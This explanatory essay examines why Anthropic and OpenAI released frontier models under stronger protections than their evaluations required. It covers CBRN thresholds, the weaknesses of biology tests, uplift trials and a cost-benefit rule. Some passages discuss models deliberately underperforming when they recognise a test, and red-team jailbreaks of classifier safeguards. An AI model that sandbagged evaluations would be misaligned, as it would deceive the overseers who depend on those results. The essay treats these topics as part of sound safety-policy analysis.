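# Releasing frontier AI models under higher security standards than evaluations require

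## What does it mean to protect a model more than its evaluations require?

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it had given any earlier model, although tests had not shown that the model needed them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards released with it, called this step "a precautionary, provisional action".

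A precautionary release here means releasing a model under stronger protection than the developer's test results have shown to be necessary. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Both decisions make sense only in light of the rules that AI developers began to write for themselves in 2023.

### The ordinary rule

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities in a model require which protections. METR, a non-profit that works on AI safety, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies. All twelve contain measures against misuse of a released model, eleven contain measures against theft of the model, and nine define levels of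 ability at which new measures are required. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer describes in advance. The threshold at issue for Claude Opus 4 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. An appendix compares what attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise, could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. Its wording is looser, "obtaining, producing, or deploying",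 so help with a single stage might be enough. Anthropic concedes in footnotes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure exactly where to draw the line. It keeps a confidential list of the specific abilities that would worry it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has two thresholds for each danger it tracks, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if the person would have lacked it even with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Critical covers, among other things, helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. High is similar to CBRN-3 because both concern people with little training and depend on uplift, which is how much more a person achieves towards a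 harmful goal with the model than without it.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out where a model stands relative to a capability threshold. In one of Anthropic's, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic judged that a model that multiplied the score by 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that one that multiplied it by five or more would add significant risk. In another evaluation, the model worked through long virology tasks by itself. A score below 50% counted towards ruling the threshold out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything between meant more testing was needed. Ruling a threshold out means showing with enough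 confidence that a model is below it. A developer with a dozen such tests can easily get mixed results that don't settle whether the model has reached the threshold.

Developers protect models with a security standard and a deployment standard. A security standard is the set of measures that protect a model's weights from theft. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it on their own machines without the developer's filters and monitoring. A deployment standard is the set of measures that stop users from misusing the model once it is available. A developer needs both to guard against a model's use in making weapons, because thieves can bypass the filters and users can misuse the model without stealing it. Other dangers can require less. For example, if a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, RSP 2.2 would require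 the stronger security standard and a written case about the risks of misaligned models, but no stronger deployment standard.

Anthropic groups its safety and security measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline, with training to refuse harmful requests and security that should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 measures must withstand persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability. ASL-3 security must also stop organised criminals and terrorist groups, but it need not stop a state programme that specifically targets the company.

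If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must hold it back from release until the matching standard is in place. Under RSP 2.2, a model that reaches CBRN-3 needs both the security and deployment standards of ASL-3. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High model needs security controls and, before outsiders can use it, safeguards against misuse. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. Much of the difficulty in applying these rules comes from models for which the developer does not know whether the threshold has been reached.

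### Three kinds of precaution

The word "precaution" covers at least three situations, and they differ in what the developer knows and in what its framework asks.

One reason to protect a model more than its evaluations require is that the developer has tested it and cannot rule out that it has passed a capability threshold. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI was in roughly the same position with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but that it would treat the model as High capability anyway. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and OpenAI reasoned that several gains that each looked minor could together take a model past the threshold.

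Early adoption differs in that the developer puts a standard in place before it thinks any model needs it. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below CBRN-3 for the baseline protections. After that launch, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided to give its next, most advanced model the stronger protections without waiting for a finding that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the measures became compulsory, and it expected to need several rounds of refinement. OpenAI makes a weaker commitment in its framework. It will start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision, but it does not commit to activating them at that point.

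Claude Opus 4 fits both descriptions, because Anthropic planned to adopt ASL-3 early before its tests proved inconclusive. The release is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would have done if tests had shown that its leading model didn't need ASL-3. The closest evidence is Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, which Anthropic left at ASL-2 after concluding that it did not need ASL-3. But Sonnet 4 was the weaker model, and the plan had been for the most advanced one.

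The remaining kind is a restriction that no framework requires. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic restricted access on its own judgment of the danger. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

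The distinction between the three cases matters because they end differently. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, more testing can settle the question. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 measures, it wrote that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below CBRN-3. Early adoption ends when the developer has a model for which the standard is required, and the same measures then become mandatory. The framework sets no exit condition for a restriction adopted outside it, so outsiders have no agreed test for when the developer should lift it.

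### When doubt is enough

The phrase "more than required" can be wrong when a developer has not determined whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it must apply a higher standard to models that reach a threshold and to models it has not yet found to be sufficiently far below one. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the RSP allows it to release a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". ASL-3 was compulsory for Claude Opus 4 under the first statement, but the second makes it sound optional.

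The two sentences are consistent if "needed" and "required" refer to different things. The danger makes protection necessary if the model can give a novice serious help with a weapon. Whether the rule makes it necessary depends on what the developer has been able to show about the model. In May 2025, Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 could give that help, and that uncertainty was enough for its policy to require protection.

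The text of RSP 2.2 bears this out. When a model is notably more capable than the last one that Anthropic tested in full (it defines this as four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements), the company has to make what it calls the required showing. This has four parts:

- a compelling case that it has mapped the likely and consequential routes to harm;
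- tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources cannot get sufficiently useful results, even from a version without safety training;
- an informal forecast of how far results will improve before the next round of testing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy places the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is still below a threshold, it promises to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The policy's glossary likewise defines ASL-3 as the level for a model that "cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate".

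Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on evaluations that the company specified in advance. Version 2.0 replaced these with an affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold, on the grounds that fixed tests may miss new risks or may be stricter than the real threshold of concern. This changes what counts as "more than required". Under fixed tests, a developer whose model stays below the cutoff has no further obligation, so any protection it adds exceeds the requirement. If the developer must instead make an affirmative case for safety, failing to do so triggers the stronger standard, and applying that standard then only meets the requirement.

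The policy gives some support to the other reading. In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw a long period in which models are "not demonstrably close" to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk, and so "choose[s]" to apply the stronger safeguards. The word "choose" suggests that this is not an obligation. The main clause also applies "after the comprehensive testing", and Anthropic was still testing Claude Opus 4 when it released the model, so the clause may not yet have applied. But the policy permits release only if the model is sufficiently far below the threshold or the stronger safeguards are in place, so Anthropic could not release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2 while the question was open. It could have held the model back until it had an answer. On this reading, it chose to release the model before then, and ASL-3 was the condition for doing so. Its early work on the protections,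 which no rule had required, made that choice possible.

OpenAI's framework places the burden of proof differently. It requires safeguards for models that reach its High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, reviews the test results and can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework does not require the group to treat a model as High when it cannot determine whether the model has crossed the threshold.

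OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, and it commits to taking that uncertainty into account. If a model might be deliberately underperforming in tests, one response OpenAI lists is to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. These provisions push the group towards caution but don't determine the result.

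Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the probability that a model has passed the threshold. Under a rule that requires a showing of safety, the protections apply as soon as *p* rises above some small value, whereas under a rule that requires a finding of danger, they apply only once *p* is large. A model with a middling *p* is therefore protected only under the first rule. RSP 2.2 is of the first type, since its test is whether the model is "unlikely" to reach a threshold, although Anthropic put less weight on ruling in and ruling out when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The Preparedness Framework reads more like the second type, with the cut-off left to the group's judgment. Neither company attached a number to its cut-off.

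The two releases of 2025 sound alike, though they probably differed in whether the company's own rules required the extra protection. Anthropic did what its policy prescribed when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI wrote that it had "chosen" a precautionary approach, which seems accurate given the wording of its framework. But one could argue that a holistic judgment may find a threshold crossed on less than definitive evidence, in which case OpenAI was also just applying its rule.

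The effect of the burden of proof depends on who decides whether the developer has met it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide. At OpenAI, the company's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can overrule. A lenient reading of Anthropic's stricter wording could easily protect less than a cautious reading of OpenAI's. The wording still affects what outsiders can hold each company to. If Anthropic had admitted that it could not rule out CBRN-3 and released the model under ASL-2 anyway, it would have broken its own policy. After a similar admission, OpenAI could have pointed out that it had never found that the model crossed the threshold.

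## Why can tests fail to show whether a model needs the stronger protection?

The burden of proof matters only when tests leave room for doubt, and tests for biological weapons risk leave a lot of it. The direct test of CBRN-3 would be to give a model to people with a science degree and see whether they could build a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so developers rely on substitutes. They start with quick biology quizzes. Then they give the model long tasks that resemble parts of the real work and have biosecurity experts question it. In a few cases, they run controlled trials in which some people get the model and others don't. The later tests are more realistic, but they take longer and are harder to repeat for every new model.

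### Quizzes and practice tasks

When models did badly on knowledge tests, their low scores were good evidence that they were below the threshold. A model that cannot answer questions about handling viruses is unlikely to guide a beginner through months of work with one. But a high score doesn't show that a model has reached the threshold, because a beginner needs much more than correct answers. Once models score well, the tests give the developer little evidence either way. Anthropic designed most of its tests for Claude Opus 4 to rule out the model having reached the threshold. Tests that could show a model has reached it are harder to build and usually need human participants.

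Models quickly surpassed experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with text and images from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Experts average 22.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released under its baseline protections, already scored higher. Anthropic therefore considered the test saturated, meaning that scores were too high to help rule anything out. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 48.3%, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes only to show the trend.

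Models were mostly below expert level in early 2023 on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology but soon approached perfect scores, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI counted the virology test as an exception, presumably because models were still far from a perfect score on it. But the expert average is a more relevant threshold than a perfect score for ruling out danger.

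Other quizzes gave results that are hard to interpret. Consultants at Deloitte wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic set the threshold at beating experts on 27 of them. Claude Opus 4 beat them on 17, one fewer than the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic thought the human grading was too unreliable for the low score to count as evidence of safety.

OpenAI had similar trouble with ChatGPT agent. On 350 virology questions, it beat the average human score of 40%, but so did the much older GPT-4o. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it fell short of 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On a third set, covering knowledge that people normally pick up from lab work or colleagues, it outscored at least four in five of the experts but stayed below the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Whether the model counts as "expert level" therefore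 depends on the test and on which experts it is compared with.

Scores can also be too high. A model that browses the web may find a published answer without having the ability the question was meant to measure. Anthropic found a version of this in its computational biology tests, where models could get very high scores by searching the literature.

Long practice tasks more closely resemble the dangerous work. In two of Anthropic's, the model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols for obtaining a virus. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one, above the 0.80 rule-in threshold, and an inconclusive 0.72 on the other. Both scores allow the model several attempts. Later Claude models scored about 0.9 on both tasks. But the tasks only require a design and instructions, so even a perfect score would not cover the laboratory work that someone would still have to do, such as keeping cells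 alive, noticing contamination and working out why an experiment failed.

### What experts can judge

Experts can look for problems that no quiz covers. For Claude Opus 4, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days in long conversations with the model, including a version trained without its usual refusals. They reported substantially increased risk in parts of the route to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The exercise had no pass mark. Instead, Anthropic asked for a judgment on whether release without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase risk, and the evidence was mixed. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tried.

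OpenAI gave seven experts three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they attempted. They thought it would most help graduate students with laboratory experience, while a beginner would still lack practical skill and judgment. They estimated that some of its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

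These opinions are informed, but they are about how somebody else would use the model. A beginner may miss a wrong reagent that an expert would spot at once. The expert also has to imagine how far the same beginner would have got with a search engine instead, because uplift depends on that comparison.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A test measures what the testers got out of the model, which may be less than a determined user could get. Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, includes better prompts, extra tools, more attempts and further training. A developer has perhaps weeks for this before release, but users can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and other people may build tools on top of it in the meantime.

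Small accidents in testing can also make a model seem less capable than it is. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long chains of searches, and it scored lower than an older model, o3, on two of the tests. Anthropic tested versions of its Claude 4 models without safeguards, to avoid refusals, but the finished models did better on one of the long virology tasks.

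The problem has continued with stronger models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, looked at a task in which models and people designed RNA sequences. The reviewers estimated that the people were given two to ten times the resources that Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models that year, was given. They were not sure this lowered the model's score, and they recommended that Anthropic show how results change when the model has more computing power.

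A model might also recognise that it is in a test and perform worse than it can. Removing the refusals doesn't exclude this, because a deliberately weak answer can look like an honest failure. Anthropic concludes in its *Risk Report* that Claude Opus 4.6 is not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. This judgment covers only that model and will be harder to make about more capable ones. Deliberate failure is mainly a problem for tests on which a developer still relies on low scores. It matters less for the quick biology tests, which models already pass.

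### Trials with people

Controlled trials avoid much of the guesswork because they measure what people achieve with the model and without it. Anthropic's trial of bioweapon planning gave these results:

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× |

Claude Opus 4 was under Anthropic's 2.8-fold line for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to the line to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections. That seems right given the margins of error. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of about 2.9. Every participant's plan also had at least one critical failure, so even the better plans were unworkable. The participants only wrote plans, and Anthropic called text-based trials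 "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on materials, persistence and practical skill.

The size of the groups is a problem in itself. Suppose that 20% of people succeed at some task without a model and 40% succeed with it. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would vary by chance between repeated trials) is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / *n* + 0.4 × 0.6 / *n*).

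A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference of 20 percentage points. With ten people per group, the standard error is 20 points, so the interval runs from about minus 19 to plus 59. A trial of that size could not distinguish a model that makes people do worse from one that raises their success rate to nearly 80%. With a hundred people per group, the interval is about 8 to 32 points, which is enough to show that the model helps, but not whether it helps a little or a lot. Anthropic's trial graded plans on a scale, which gives more information per person than pass or fail, but eight to ten people is still very few.

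Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, and everyone did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to show much about uplift, but it suggested that beginners might be less helpless in a laboratory than many had assumed. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics.

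*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, run by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers used a harmless virus, and the staff who assessed the samples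 did not know which group had produced them.

Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with models hindering people and with models more than doubling their chances of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. They calculate that, with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

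The trial is more informative in percentage points. The interval for the difference runs from roughly minus 10 to plus 7, so the gain of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for is very unlikely. The difference was also smaller than forecast. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were 12% without models and 27% with them.

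There were signs that models helped with individual steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had more completions on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, but only after seeing how few people had finished. This gave an estimated 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end is below Anthropic's 2.8-fold line, but Anthropic used that line for complete acquisition plans, and Hong and colleagues warn that their figures may not represent the worst case.

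Part of the reason is that participants may not have got the most out of the models. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image, although models could have used photographs to help diagnose problems. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and beginners would have struggled to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

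A second trial, with models of the same generation, had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so they were not using the models' full ability.

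The two trials can both be right because they tested different tasks. Models helped beginners a great deal with problems on a screen and much less with work at a laboratory bench. How dangerous this makes a model depends on how much of the difficulty of building a weapon comes from tacit knowledge, or practical skill that is hard to put into words. Most of the experts Anthropic consulted thought tacit knowledge was important, but some thought its importance was overstated. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on it as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemical syntheses needed for an explosive.

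The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half the beginners learned to grow cells without any AI, although researchers had expected that task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But very few completed the whole sequence. Real attackers would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the laboratory trial, argues that models will make experts dangerous before they make novices dangerous. That may be true, but it is mainly an objection to where the thresholds are set. CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High threshold are about novices, so a trial with experts would not settle whether a model had reached either one.

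### The zone of ambiguity

In its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described this situation for biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low, but the tests were too weak to support a strong argument that the risk was high. The thresholds were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. It had looked to the laboratory trial for better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the results arrived.

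The delay is hard to avoid. A co-author of the trial wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Setting it up took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what large biology quizzes cost to develop, so the main shortage is of people who can run such studies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that had reported such a trial by July 2025.

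The METR article proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from individual releases, to check what the quick tests' results mean. Between trials, developers would rely on being able to tighten safeguards if a later trial revealed a problem. This works while a model stays on the developer's own machines, but not once anyone can download the weights.

Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial or the expert sessions on known weapons for Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Risk Report* gives the results for Opus 4 instead. Since Opus 4, it has applied ASL-3 to any model that does as well or better on automated tests, and it has kept the expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for the baseline. This is a sensible way to save money if the stronger protections will apply anyway, but it means nobody is collecting the evidence that could show whether the most capable models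 need them. Anthropic still describes "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and its tests use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

The doubt about novices may not be permanent. By September 2026, according to the outside review of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was treating several models as able to give people with basic training significant help with known weapons. But the same difficulty had reappeared at the higher threshold the review considered, where a model could replace the rare expertise needed for new weapons. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 was probably below this threshold, but noted that the conclusion rested heavily on the judgment of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had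 reported no outside check.

### Why hacking is easier to check

Tests of hacking ability are easier to score than many others because a break-in either works or it doesn't. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a message to recover a hidden piece of text. A model that returns the right text has usually done the work, so no grader has to judge the answer. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times, which would be impossible with an eight-week laboratory course. It also built a small imitation of an online shop's network and told the model to steal data from it. ChatGPT agent and the earlier models failed both unaided and with hints, but they could succeed when OpenAI supplied part of the code. OpenAI placed the model below its High threshold for hacking.

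These tests also have weaknesses. Solutions to public challenges may be online, so OpenAI focused on results without browsing. ChatGPT agent identified one user name on the practice network more often than other models did, probably by guessing. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools and attempts it had. Practice networks are also easier to attack than a well-defended company.

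A success in a cyber test is much stronger evidence than a success in a biology test. If a model writes an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a current web browser, another tester can run the code against the same version on a closed network to see whether it works. If it does, the model has shown the dangerous ability itself without harming anyone, whereas biologists have no safe way to run an equivalent test with a pandemic virus.

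## Why would a developer act before the danger is shown?

If a developer waits for proof that its model can help a beginner cause a pandemic, that proof may come only from an attack. A month before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

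This argument rests on the difference in harm between two mistakes. Adding an unnecessary protection uses computing power and engineers' time and frustrates some users, but the developer can remove it later, whereas leaving out a necessary one could lead to many deaths. Taken alone, this argument would justify almost any restriction, because one can always imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh the drawbacks. The developer also needs at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is and how serious the protection's drawbacks are. Developers have more specific reasons for acting early too, some of which have little to do with weapons.

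### Theft, practice, speed and reputation

The risk of theft is the clearest reason to act early. A developer that finds its filters too weak can tighten them for every user, but it can do nothing about a stolen copy of the weights. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes in a footnote that withdrawing a model from the public ends the risk from outside users and stopping internal use ends the risk from staff, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company holds the weights. These points support early weight security much more strongly than early filters. They also imply that release day is late to start securing the weights, since thieves can take them as soon as the model exists.

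Acting early also gave Anthropic the practice it wanted, some of it before Claude Opus 4. It equipped Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its new classifier guards, which are separate AI systems that read a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content, and paid outsiders to look for ways past them. This and other testing revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse), and Anthropic found remedies for them. For security, the company also had to work out where its data was going so that it could limit how fast data left the systems that hold the weights. OpenAI likewise ran early versions of its safeguards on o3 and other models below its High threshold, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review.

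Practice with the protections is only valuable if a later model will need them. Later models do seem to have needed them, since by September 2026 Anthropic was treating several as able to give novices significant help. A developer could get some of the practice more easily, for example by running classifiers that record harmful requests without blocking them, but that wouldn't show how scientists react to blocked answers or how attackers adapt to them.

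Applying a higher standard as a precaution can also let a developer release a model sooner. Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Without ASL-3 protections, Claude Opus 4 would have had to wait for that determination, and the large laboratory trial reported its results only nine months after the model's release. Losing nine months of sales of a leading model would probably have cost far more than the filters, so a company that cared only about revenue might have made the same choice. The choice is therefore weak evidence of how cautious Anthropic is. This approach also works only while the developer can meet the next standard up. Anthropic had to rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4, whose safeguards it had barely defined.

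Developers also have reputations to protect. They publish their doubts in system cards, so if somebody used a poorly protected model in an attack, everyone could read that the company had known of the danger. But outsiders can see an announcement more easily than they can judge the protections behind it. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some companies' defences were hard to break, while attackers could jailbreak other companies' models quickly and cheaply.

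Developers' legal exposure has grown since the two releases of 2025. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the law penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework but not for falling short of any shared standard. This gives a developer with a strict framework a legal reason to protect a model when in doubt, but it also gives developers a reason to write looser frameworks.

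### A rule for deciding

None of these reasons indicates how likely the danger has to be before protection is worthwhile. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of protecting a model for a year with the cost. It has five inputs:

- *p*, the probability that the model is over the threshold;
- *L*, the expected loss if it is over the threshold and the developer does nothing;
- *r*, the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent;
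- *m*, the share that attackers could not cause with other available models;
- *C*, the cost of the protection, including what legitimate users lose.

The developer should protect the model if

*p* × *m* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The break-even probability is therefore *C* / (*m* × *r* × *L*). *L* is an average over many possible outcomes. Even if a model is over the threshold, the most likely outcome in a given year may be that nobody attempts an attack.

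Suppose that protection costs $50 million, the expected loss is $10 billion, safeguards prevent 80% of it, and attackers could cause half of it with other models anyway. Protection is then worthwhile if *p* exceeds 1.25%. If attackers could cause 95% of the loss with other models, *m* falls to 0.05 and the break-even *p* rises to 12.5%. The table keeps *C* at $50 million and *r* at 0.8. These figures are illustrative.

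| Expected loss (*L*) | Break-even *p* if *m* = 0.5 | Break-even *p* if *m* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 12.5% | never worthwhile |
| $10 billion | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.125% | 1.25% |

The other reasons for acting early mostly change the inputs. Practice and an earlier release benefit the developer, so they reduce *C*, and an earlier release could make it negative. Reputation and law matter because the developer pays *C* while other people suffer most of *L*. If a company expected lawsuits and lost customers to cost it only 1% of a $10 billion loss, protection would not pay for itself even if the company were certain that the model was over the threshold.

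The rule handles theft less well. A thief who copies an unprotected model this year can still use it in later years, so *L* has to include those years too.

### The numbers nobody knows

No test measures *p* directly, and people who have seen much of the same evidence disagree about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The results of the laboratory trial of models from that period were compatible with no benefit, and Parry and colleagues found that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak after seeing them. Brent and McKelvey, by contrast, think safety assessments understate the danger.

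*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate *L* for biology. The model starts with the number of people who have some relevant training and the means to attempt an attack. It then estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those would try in a given year, how many the authorities would stop, how often a release would start an epidemic and how many people would die. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

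With an *L* of that size, protection would be worthwhile even at a very small *p*. But expected deaths in the scenario range from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would become radicalised and whether their virus would work. Amodei says the best objection to worrying about biology is a related one, that the people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He thinks this is too flimsy a protection to rely on.

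A model could also pass CBRN-3 without meeting the conditions of Righetti's scenario. Judging by the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models probably did not enable an extra 10% of novices to make a virus. Parry and colleagues also found that if a future trial showed a fivefold gain in the laboratory, forecasters would expect an outbreak to be only twice as likely.

Expert forecasts offer some support for a high *r*. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and fell back to 0.4% with a package of countermeasures. On these medians, the package removes about 89% of the added risk.

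However, the package included closed weights for all frontier models, defences against jailbreaks, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. One company can provide only part of those measures. When Amodei wrote, the United States had no federal screening requirement, and he cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The experts also underestimated AI progress. Most of them expected models to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

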